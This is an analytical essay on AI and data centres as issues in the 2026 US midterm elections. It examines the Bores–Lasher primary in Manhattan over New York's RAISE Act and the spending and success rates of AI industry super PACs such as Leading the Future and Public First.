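Trump tried again by executive order that December. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that an executive order could not override state legislatures. He had just proposed parental controls over chatbots and a right for local governments to refuse data centres. These Republicans argued mainly for protecting children and preserving local control. A voter could agree with their whole case without believing that AI might escape human control.

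Republican candidates who sided with the White House talked about China. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas all said on their websites that China must not overtake the United States in AI. All three won House primaries in March 2026, according to Good Morning America (2026). AI industry super PACs supported them, yet The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of those groups' advertisements did not explicitly mention AI. Donors and reporters could easily find the statements on the candidates' websites, but the groups paying for television advertisements apparently preferred to address ordinary voters on other subjects.

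J. Stuart Adams, the Republican president of Utah's state senate, tried to repair his image on data centres in the last days of his primary campaign but unexpectedly lost. A dispute like this should hurt a Republican most in a primary, where angry supporters can vote against him without electing a Democrat. But Adams had been in office for years, and voters presumably had other complaints about him.

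### Pausing construction and pausing AI

A moratorium on new data centres can serve three purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a national moratorium, and Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship on a state version. Such a halt protects neighbours and electricity customers. It would also slow AI development if it lasted long enough for companies to run short of computing power. Chakrabarti wanted it as leverage to make companies accept regulation. A voter who hears "moratorium" in an advertisement cannot tell which purpose the candidate has in mind.

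Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, published separate papers, one on data centres and another, "First, Do No Harm: AI Under Democracy", on preventing harm from AI and putting it under democratic control. Other Democrats wanted to allow data centres to be built but charge for them. Kathy Hochul, seeking re-election as governor of New York, promised to make data centres pay more tax, as GZERO Media (2026) reported.

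Jobs got less attention than the public's worries would suggest, perhaps because candidates had few policies to offer. The Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just started. When asked how policymakers could respond, he told the webinar that Mills covered, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet."

### How often candidates raised AI

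The Washington Post searched candidates' websites in 2026 and found AI or data centres listed as an issue in 40% of races, more often than Israel, manufacturing or racism and slightly less often than guns. These figures come from Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*. A race seems to count if any candidate in it raised the subject, so the share of candidates who did could be much smaller. With five candidates in a race, each with an independent 10% chance of mentioning AI, the share of races with at least one mention would be:

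1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The Post also split the mentions by party.

| Subject on candidates' websites | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Broad harms of AI | 90% | 10% |
| Data centres | 84% | 16% |
| Use by police and the military | 77% | 23% |
| Children's safety | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Broad benefits of AI | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

Gizmodo's numbers are almost certainly each party's share of the mentions of a subject, since every row adds up to 100%, although Gizmodo presents them as how often each party's candidates brought it up. They therefore don't mean that nine in ten Democrats warned about AI, and they can't be used to tell whether data centres came up more often than jobs. Democrats account for 70% of the mentions even of AI's benefits, which suggests that they wrote about AI more overall, so their share on jobs and children is unremarkable.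 Republicans stand out on China, and Democrats on data centres and general harms, a category that could include anything from fraud to extinction.

Tech Oversight, an advocacy group hostile to the big technology companies, published the widest count of advertisements, *The AI Election* (2026), just before the vote. Its staff searched television captions, radio and online advertising libraries from July to the end of October. They found what they call "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress or governor, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The messages were more common in the seats that House Democrats most wanted to flip (74%) than in those where they were defending a vulnerable member (about half). This is the pattern one would expect of a line of attack, which is more useful to challengers than to incumbents.

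The title of Tech Oversight's report overstates what its method can show. The listed search terms include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search counts an advertisement about a congressman's ties to Jeff Bezos, but could miss one about rogue AI. Tech Oversight included any campaign that ran at least one matching advertisement, however little the campaign spent on it. It reports that the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, blamed data centres for rising bills. The group also found candidates who warned of AI's dangers, and lists these warnings among the more novel approaches.

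Advertising spending gives a better idea of what the parties emphasised. AdImpact recorded more than $45 million spent on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and August 2026, split almost evenly between the parties, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Republicans and Democrats made much the same complaint, that data centres get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills. But by the end of October, Republicans had paid for only $28 million, or about 16%, of the $173 million spent during the general election, and Democrats for nearly all the rest, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing.

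When reporters asked AdImpact for an advertisement that openly made a positive case for data centres, it could not identify one. Campaign professionals disagree about most things, so this is fairly strong evidence that they thought such a case would not win over voters. Voters therefore heard only one side, which could have made data centres less popular.

Smaller campaigns also took up data centres. By late September, more than 700 candidates had run online advertisements about them, according to an Absecon Group analysis reported by Greenwood (2026) in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*. In one state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, the two parties together spent over $4 million on the subject.

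AI was, however, a minor theme in broadcast advertising overall. Up to June, 55% of television airings in congressional races mentioned Trump, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). Texas ranked fifth among states in spending on data centre advertisements, at a little over $11 million. Even if all of that had gone into the state's Senate race, it would have been only about 2% of the race's $590 million total.

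### What a candidate experiment could show

Counting messages shows what campaigns believed, and they may have been wrong. Researchers can test voters' preferences more directly by inventing pairs of candidates, varying their positions on AI at random and asking people to choose between them. If party and background vary independently, this shows how much the position itself adds to a candidate's support. Leeper and Robison's experiment used this design but didn't cover AI.

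Such experiments tend to exaggerate what would happen in an election. *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, Trevor Incerti's 2020 review of research on whether voters punish corrupt politicians, found that survey respondents penalised corrupt invented candidates by about 32 percentage points. But when researchers gave real voters information about real incumbents, the average effect was about zero.

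Respondents in a survey experiment read both candidates' positions just before choosing, whereas actual voters may never learn them, or may also hear the opponent argue that safety laws will cost jobs. Real candidates also have names, histories and a party the voter may have supported for decades. Suppose an experiment found that promising to regulate AI made people 8 percentage points more likely to pick a candidate. If only a quarter of actual voters knew that the candidates differed, the gain would shrink to about 2 points, and party loyalty could reduce it further. If both candidates made the promise, as in San Francisco, neither would gain an advantage from it.

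### Early positions for 2028

Several politicians often mentioned as presidential candidates had records on AI by the end of 2026. Newsom had vetoed one safety law and signed a milder one, so he can present himself as a regulator to some audiences and as a friend of the industry to others. Josh Shapiro declared Pennsylvania "all in on AI" in 2025 and was calling for new guardrails by the following summer. Ocasio-Cortez had called for the data centre moratorium. Representative Ro Khanna had proposed a federal AI regulator, which Wiener said he would support. Among Republicans, Vice-President JD Vance had long-standing ties to Silicon Valley investors who wanted lighter rules, and DeSantis had defended the states' right to make their own AI rules.

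An analyst quoted by GZERO Media early in 2026 suggested watching for a politician who would build a coalition on AI as Trump did on trade in 2016, by taking up a grievance that neither party was voicing. By November so many Democrats were campaigning on data centres that there was less opportunity to do this with that issue than with AI risk, which few candidates had made central to their campaigns. Geography still favours data centres as an issue. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $60 million on advertisements about them in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, which have been decisive in recent presidential elections.

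## The 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the main target of the AI industry's super PACs, lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan to Micah Lasher by about four points on 23 June 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, wrote that neither AI network got what it had paid for. Others have treated the result as a warning to politicians who want to regulate AI, or as proof that attacking such politicians backfires.

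### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side and has a master's degree in computer science. From 2014 he worked for Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. He left in 2019, saying he objected to its renewed contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bloomberg News later published conflicting accounts of his departure, which Bores disputed. Upper East Side voters elected him to the State Assembly, the lower house of New York's legislature, in 2022.

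Alex Bores co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. It required them to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

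Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders accepted a much weaker text. The new text dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, leaving the state no power under the act to keep them off the market, and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and much of its wording follows California's SB 53. It kept the 72-hour deadline, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The act is now mostly a duty to disclose, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) also described it, and New York can fine a company for hiding an accident.

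*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Bores had written one of the strictest state AI laws and was promising to pursue similar rules in Congress, so he threatened the network's plans at both levels. The timing may also have mattered, because the network singled him out in November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to sign. Attacking the bill's author could also warn other New York legislators.

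The seat was another reason to act early, because its winner could stay in Congress for decades. Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, had served for more than three decades. The district is also safe for Democrats, who outnumber Republicans there by more than six to one (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*).

### From the announcement to the vote

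The Federal Election Commission received Bores's statement of candidacy on 20 October 2025 (FEC, 2025). He said he was running because of what fast-moving technology was doing to American democracy, and pointed to President Trump's closeness to technology executives.

City & State (2026) reported that Bores led the field in fundraising at the start of the year and had collected more than $260,000 from addresses inside the district. That was about 12% of his total, which implies that he had raised some $2.2 million. Some of his donors worked in the industry he wanted to regulate. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists 122 contributions from staff at five technology companies, worth about $357,000. Anthropic's employees gave $186,000 of this and OpenAI's gave $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

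By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against Bores. Public First, the rival network backed by Anthropic, then entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, put much of its effort into subjects other than AI. Its best-known attack linked Bores to ICE through his years at Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir, so the attack can hardly have reflected the donors' real objection to Bores. But it made sense in a Democratic primary, where most voters strongly opposed Trump's deportations and few were likely to turn against a candidate for asking AI companies to publish safety plans.

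Nobody seems to have counted how many advertisements in the race mentioned AI, but some on Bores's side brought up the AI industry's role. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) describes one devoted to exposing Think Big's donors, made by DREAM NYC, a super PAC funded largely by an Anthropic employee. A viewer with no opinion on AI safety could still respond to it out of dislike for billionaires who fund Trump.

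Bores used the attacks in the same way, telling voters that choosing one of his opponents meant choosing unregulated AI. This was an exaggeration. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. Bores had also co-sponsored a moratorium bill, and when The New Yorker interviewed him, he couldn't name any policy disagreement with Lasher.

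Bores's rivals used his wealthy supporters against him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, paid for a $3.5 million super PAC called You Can Push Back, saying Think Big's attacks disgusted him. Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, said Bores would serve the cryptocurrency industry. His opponents also argued that Anthropic's reputation for responsibility was a smokescreen and that the company wanted an ally in Congress. By early June the candidates were arguing on stage about the tech industry's influence, according to ABC News' *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district* (2026).

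Polls differed on who was ahead. The last public poll, by Emerson College on 21 May, showed Bores and Lasher close together, according to AIChief. At least one local journalist considered Bores the front-runner, while others expected Lasher to inherit Nadler's voters.

Most of the AI-related spending came after that poll. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists about $3.7 million that Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, reported spending on Bores between 15 and 18 June, though several entries are identical and a few could be duplicates. In the same four days, Think Big reported one batch of mail, which cost $70,738.

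City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gave these results with 98% of the ballot scanners reporting. Three lesser-known candidates shared what was left.

| Candidate | Known for | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | Upper West Side assemblyman, former Nadler aide | 39% |
| Alex Bores | Upper East Side assemblyman, RAISE Act | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | Kennedy's grandson, large social media following | 11% |
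| Nina Schwalbe | Scientist | 7% |
| George Conway | Former Republican who promised to impeach Trump | 6% |

### How much the two sides spent

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to more than $39 million, mostly because they include different groups.

| Spending counted | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two AI networks | – | – | $21.3m | Sledge |
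| The two AI networks | over $8.1m | about $15m | about $23m | Stan |
| AI-linked groups, including Larsen's | about $8m | about $18m | about $26m | City & State, from Politico |
| AI super PACs on both sides | $8m | $19m | $27m | Rogelberg |
| AI and technology groups | – | – | over $29m | WYSU |
| All outside groups | – | – | over $39m | Campbell and Wuthmann |

Sledge's figure is the most reliable for the two networks because it comes from an analysis of federal filings that covers only their spending. All the counts put the attacks at about $8 million. Subtracting Stan's figure of $8.1 million for the attacks from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Public First's support of Bores, nearly $2 million less than Stan reported. Late filings could explain the gap, or the two counts may have treated allied committees differently.

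Larsen's $3.5 million raises the support for Bores to between $16.7 million and $18.5 million. Smaller committees such as DREAM NYC add a little more, which brings the total close to Politico's $18 million.

Nuestro PAC, which says it represents Latino interests, spent about another $3 million attacking Lasher in a race with no leading Latino candidate. One of its main donors had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and City & State suspected that the attacks were part of the fight over AI. If WYSU's total includes Nuestro PAC's spending, that would explain why it is about $3 million higher than Politico's. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, gave the last $10 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher, his former aide.

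Bores therefore had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but that comparison leaves out the support Lasher received. Lasher benefited from about $18 million in outside spending, counting Bloomberg's spending on him and the attacks on Bores. Bores benefited from about $21 million, counting the support for him and Nuestro's attacks on Lasher. Bores thus lost a race in which outside spending was roughly even between the two leading candidates.

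### Why Lasher won

Lasher had the support of almost all the local party figures who were likely to influence voters. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Hochul, who had also once employed him, stood beside him on election night. According to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), he presented himself as the most experienced candidate, although he was only in his first term in the Assembly. A campaign volunteer told Campbell and Wuthmann that she thought Lasher knew the most about policy and would get the most done. Her reasons did not depend on a view about AI, though she was hardly a typical voter.

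Geography also helped Lasher. The district joins the Upper West Side, which he represented, to the Upper East Side, which Bores represented. When redistricting combined them in 2022, Nadler, from the West Side, beat Carolyn Maloney, a long-serving congresswoman from the East Side. Lasher started with Nadler's endorsement and home territory, which could easily have been worth four points.

The crowded field might also have cost Bores the seat. New York City uses ranked ballots in its primaries for mayor and council, but not for Congress, so the 26% who chose someone else had no say between the top two. If all of them had voted in a two-man race and a share *s* had backed Bores, he would have won if:

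35 + 26*s* > 39 + 26(1 − *s*)

This works out at just under 58%, so Bores would have needed a clear majority of the other candidates' supporters, which is possible but not the default assumption. If Schlossberg alone had withdrawn, more than two-thirds of his voters would have had to choose Bores.

Leading the Future may still have caused Bores's defeat. Its $8 million decided the race if it moved slightly more than 2 percent of voters from Bores to Lasher. The ICE attacks could plausibly have done that in a district where many people were angry about deportations. But Bores's supporters had more than enough money to answer the attacks, and their advertisements presumably won him some votes too. The result shows only the net effect of both sides' advertising and everything else that happened in eight months.

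Defeating Bores also wasn't much of a victory over AI regulation. Lasher told the companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same agenda on AI as Bores. Leading the Future failed if it wanted a representative who would leave the industry alone. If it wanted to frighten other politicians, its success depends more on what they concluded from the race than on who won.

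### Did the attacks help Bores?

Within days of becoming the super PAC's target in November 2025, Bores told Wired he thought the move had backfired. He had a point about publicity, since the attacks made him famous as the man the AI industry wanted to stop, and few state assembly members get national coverage for a bill their governor hasn't yet signed.

After the vote, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto responded that it would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework for AI.

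Bores's support did rise, but Calvin gives the attacks too much credit for it. A little-known legislator who raises $2 million and campaigns for eight months ought to rise from single digits anyway. Several rivals also dropped out, which left more voters for the remaining candidates. Above all, Bores's allies spent more than $18 million supporting him. His rise counts as a backlash only if the term includes the advertising his supporters bought in response to the attacks. Without that advertising, his support might have fallen.

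The timing of the spending also gives Calvin's argument little support. Around the start of June, Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million spent for Bores and $4.2 million against him. More than two-thirds of the supporting money was therefore spent in roughly the last three weeks, after an Emerson poll had already shown him level with Lasher. He lost by four points. Polls of a House primary are too imprecise to establish that he lost ground, but the heaviest spending for him produced no obvious gain.

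The outside spending in support of Bores may have hurt him. As long as Leading the Future was the only network spending, he could present himself as a lone legislator facing the industry. Once Anthropic-backed groups and a cryptocurrency billionaire were paying for his advertisements, Lasher could object to both sides, as he did in his victory speech. Lasher also had a billionaire backer, Bloomberg, but Bloomberg was a familiar figure in the district and not part of the AI industry.

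Bores's supporters make the broader claim that the money raised the profile of AI itself. Axios agreed, writing that industry-backed groups had made the technology a more visible issue for voters. There is good evidence of this among journalists, donors and politicians, who followed a Manhattan primary as a test of AI policy, but little among voters in general. Few people mentioned technology in response to Gallup's open question that summer. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Publicity around Bores could explain some of that gain, but rising electricity bills and fights over data centres were also making AI a more important issue.

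### What one Manhattan primary can tell us

The district's voters were far from typical Americans. The district is among the richest and best educated in the country, and many of its voters work in finance, law and the media, where people had reason to follow AI closely. Land in Manhattan is too expensive for the enormous data centres that alarmed voters elsewhere, so the race is more useful for understanding voters' views on AI risk than most of the November contests, in which it is hard to separate worries about AI from worries about data centres. New York allows only registered Democrats to vote in a Democratic primary, so the race is weak evidence about Republicans, or about anyone choosing between a Republican and a Democrat.

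Bores and Lasher, who had both put their names to the RAISE Act, together won 74% of the vote. That total doesn't show whether their voters cared about regulating AI or had even heard of the act. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg he wasn't convinced that AI was a top priority for voters.

Scott Wiener, who won in San Francisco, had also written an AI safety law, received Anthropic-backed support and faced an opponent endorsed by the retiring incumbent. The position he and Bores shared can't by itself explain why Bores lost and Wiener won, but Wiener's longer record and Lasher's local advantages might.

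The New York result suggests that championing AI regulation need not ruin a candidate's chances. Bores made it the centre of his campaign and still won more than a third of the vote in a field of eight, despite $8 million spent on attacks against him. He had warned that the industry's spending would deter others from regulating AI. But he had wealthy allies to answer the attacks, which other candidates may not have. Kovacevich thought another such battle was unlikely.

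## AI super PACs: how they work and what their money achieved

AI super PACs attacked Bores more heavily than any other candidate in 2026, but they spent money on 68 House and Senate seats. Stan puts the total at $79 million, citing Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the technology writer Molly White. That was about 2% of the more than $4 billion spent on advertising for House and Senate races, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The donors had copied their method from the cryptocurrency industry.

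### The method that Fairshake used

Cryptocurrency companies and their investors set up the super PAC Fairshake because they wanted friendlier federal rules. Its method has four steps.

1. Collect far more money than any single race needs, and make sure politicians know the total. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's effort in the 2024 elections at $200 million.
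2. Spend heavily in a few races that people will notice. Early in 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. That autumn it spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Both lost.
3. Give smaller sums to many candidates in both parties who will probably win anyway. Fairshake's lead committee passes money to one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, as Citation Needed's *Networks* describes.
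4. Leave everyone else in Congress to work out what opposing the industry might cost them.

After Brown's defeat, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might well have lost without the advertising. But the method can work even if the money didn't decide the race, as long as other senators suspect that it did. The lesson for them, according to Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

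In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that companies peg to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. CNBC attributes the law to Fairshake's spending. The spending may have contributed, but the new president had also promised to help the crypto industry. Few voters had strong feelings about stablecoins, so legislators could give way to Fairshake with little risk of losing votes. Giving way to the AI industry in 2026 was riskier because many voters disliked data centres.

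### Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reported in August that a new network, Leading the Future, would back AI-friendly politicians of both parties with $100 million in state and national elections. The network shares a strategist with Fairshake, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been a main funder of both.

Four donors gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The lead committee funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones, but buys no advertisements for candidates itself. In mid-October 2026 the network added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centres.

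The network has claimed to have raised much more than this, $125 million by the end of 2025 and more than $140 million by the following April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). About $60 million of that doesn't appear in the super PACs' receipts. Some may have been pledges that donors hadn't yet paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors and has reportedly hired lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. A large announced total is useful to a group that wants to frighten legislators, even if some of the money never arrives.

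The network's policy aims are less extreme than its opponents suggest. Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the network wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposed all state laws. He pointed out that it supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it. The network still spent $8 million opposing the man who wrote the stronger version.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

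Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. The network has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson told CNBC he could accept preemption if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach" first. The two networks therefore disagree more about how strict national rules must be than about whether they should replace state ones.

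A non-profit, Public First Action, sits above the super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", WYSU reported. By November the company had given $40 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat. Anthropic made it a condition that Public First Action not use the money to "influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. A spokesman told CNBC that the money was for educating the public about AI policy.

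Federal filings that Koltai examined show that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to the Democratic arm, $7.9 million to the Republican arm and $1 million to a third super PAC, or $24.3 million in all. If the non-profit has kept to Anthropic's terms, all of that money came from other donors. Most of them are unknown, because a non-profit of this kind doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer made the same calculation earlier in the year, when the sum was at least $5.5 million, and argued that a movement asking AI companies for transparency should be transparent itself.

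Anthropic's gift probably still helps pay for campaigns indirectly, because a non-profit that can cover its policy work with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for elections. The condition also doesn't apply to the company's staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million in May 2026, and five of his colleagues gave almost $2.2 million more the next month, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

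### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta aimed its spending at state legislatures, where most American AI laws have been passed. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), it put $45 million into one committee to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two others, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. These figures may overlap, because another tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for the first committee and $20 million for a California committee, which also totals $65 million.

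By June, Meta's two best-funded committees had spent nothing, and its others had spent only $1.9 million, on state races in Texas and Illinois. A California state legislator could know about that $20 million without seeing an advertisement. The $79 million covers only congressional races, so it excludes Meta's state spending.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes two smaller groups that set out to punish politicians close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance takes money from technology workers and teachers' unions, and a former official of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps to lead Tomorrow Together. Another smaller group, Alliance for a Better Future, took the other side and promoted Republican Senate candidates who favoured AI.

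### Advertisements about something else

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns that the AI networks and their affiliates paid for. In Utah, Think Big told Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission told Republicans that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. Public First's arms also took opposite positions on Trump in their Texas advertisements for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

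Television advertisements followed the same pattern. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission spent about $372,000 to air its Gober advertisement across his district. In the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised Democrats a fight against Trump and support for liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned their own industries, according to Fortune (2026).

The industry's donors understandably avoided talking about AI, since most voters disagreed with them on it. Public First also often advertised on other subjects, even though its supporters say that AI safety wins votes and it had the money to test messages. It may have wanted to elect sympathetic candidates with whatever argument worked best in each district. That is a sensible way to gain allies in Congress, but it suggests that the network's own strategists didn't think AI was the best argument available.

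Leaving AI out of the ads also hides who is paying, and a group name such as Think Big or Jobs and Democracy gives viewers little reason to be suspicious. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), a survey experiment by the political scientists Ridout, Franz and Fowler, found that an ad from an unknown group worked better than the same ad from a candidate, but that telling people about the group's donors removed much of the advantage.

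Opponents can reverse this by naming the donors. In North Carolina, Tech Oversight recorded an advertisement attacking Laurie Buckhout for accepting help from an AI super PAC. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 supporting her in the Republican primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). She lost, and the industry's support may have hurt her more than it helped, although it was also a very bad year for Republicans.

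Few groups argued openly for AI. Alliance for a Better Future did in Kansas, where it warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit". It spent only $81,000 supporting Senator Roger Marshall, who lost.

### The payments through Delaware

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission whom they pay. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that works for stricter enforcement of election law, complained that Think Big and American Mission were evading this duty. Think Big had reported paying about 97% of its money to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission nearly all of its money to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave the addresses of mail centres in Nevada. Neither had a website, and the group found no other clients for them except, in Summit Ridge's case, a Florida committee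 in the same network.

A super PAC can normally report a payment to a consultant without listing everyone the consultant pays. The complaint argues that this rule doesn't cover these payments because the companies aren't real consultants. American Mission had reported buying television production, text messages, website services and even banking fees from a firm that was a few months old. The complaint says that if the companies only pass the money on, the super PACs must name the businesses that did the work.

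The evidence is circumstantial, and a new firm with one client can be a genuine business. In June, American Mission (2026) reported another payment of $101,980 to Summit Ridge. By late October, more than $30 million had gone through such companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

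The complaint concerns where the money ended up. The donors and candidates are still on record, so it doesn't cast doubt on the totals for each race. But outsiders can't check which advertising agencies and pollsters work for the network, or whether any of them also work for the candidates it supports, which might be illegal coordination.

### Where the money went

Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by the last week of October. Roughly $3 million, or 5% of the combined total, had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's general election spending later reached about $10 million, most of it in safe seats.

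The Leading the Future network spent $37.6 million very unevenly across 50 races, according to Citation Needed. Almost all of the $8.2 million it spent opposing candidates was used against Bores, and it spent nothing against any Republican. Another $5.2 million supported Darline Graham in South Carolina. The remaining 48 races received an average of about $500,000 each. This pattern resembles Fairshake's method of spending heavily against one candidate and modestly in support of many others.

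Public First concentrated its money even more. Its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million by 1 December, $15 million of it on Bores, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. Its Republican arm spent $7.9 million, with no more than $1.5 million on any one candidate, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The network therefore spent more than half of its money on Bores, who lost.

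The loss in South Carolina was the industry's largest in a competitive general election. Stan puts it at $4.8 million, and other counts run from $3.2 million to $5.2 million, depending on their dates and how they treat late filings. Some of the money helped Graham win her primary runoff, so the networks didn't lose all of it in November.

Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million by July and still had $51.2 million, according to a snapshot in Citation Needed's *Networks*. It spent only about $13 million in the next four months, which included the general election. Sledge attributes the slowdown to donors noticing how unpopular AI had become, and the timing fits that explanation. But primaries also offered better value from the start, since half a million dollars has more effect there than in a November race full of other advertising.

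### What a 91% success rate means

After the midterms, a spokesman for Fairshake told a newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In White's own count, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) = 84 / 92 ≈ 91%

10 / 18 ≈ 56%

Fairshake's 91% success rate reflects its choice of races much more than the effect of its money. A donor with no influence who backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin in the other 18 races would expect to win nine of those 18, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90%. A network that lost all 18 competitive races would still have had a success rate of 80%.

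White's distinction could understate the network's influence. For general elections, her tracker uses the Cook Political Report's independent ratings as they stood in late October, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. If early advertising had already turned a close race into a comfortable one, the tracker would count the result as an easy win and the network would get no credit. That seems unlikely to have happened in many of the 74, since most American seats are safe for one party regardless of advertising.

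The AI networks' records depend just as much on which races are counted. In early July, CNBC counted 25 winners among the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were over. Including the race in which it opposed Bores, the group's record was 26 out of 27. Gage gives the main results from November.

| Group | The favourable count | A stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 84 of 92 races (91%) | 10 of 18 competitive races (56%) |
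| Leading the Future | 26 of 27 primaries by early July (96%) | None of 3 competitive general election races, or 1 of 4 with Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | 10 of 11 primaries by early July (91%) | 4 of 8 November races against another party or an independent (50%) |
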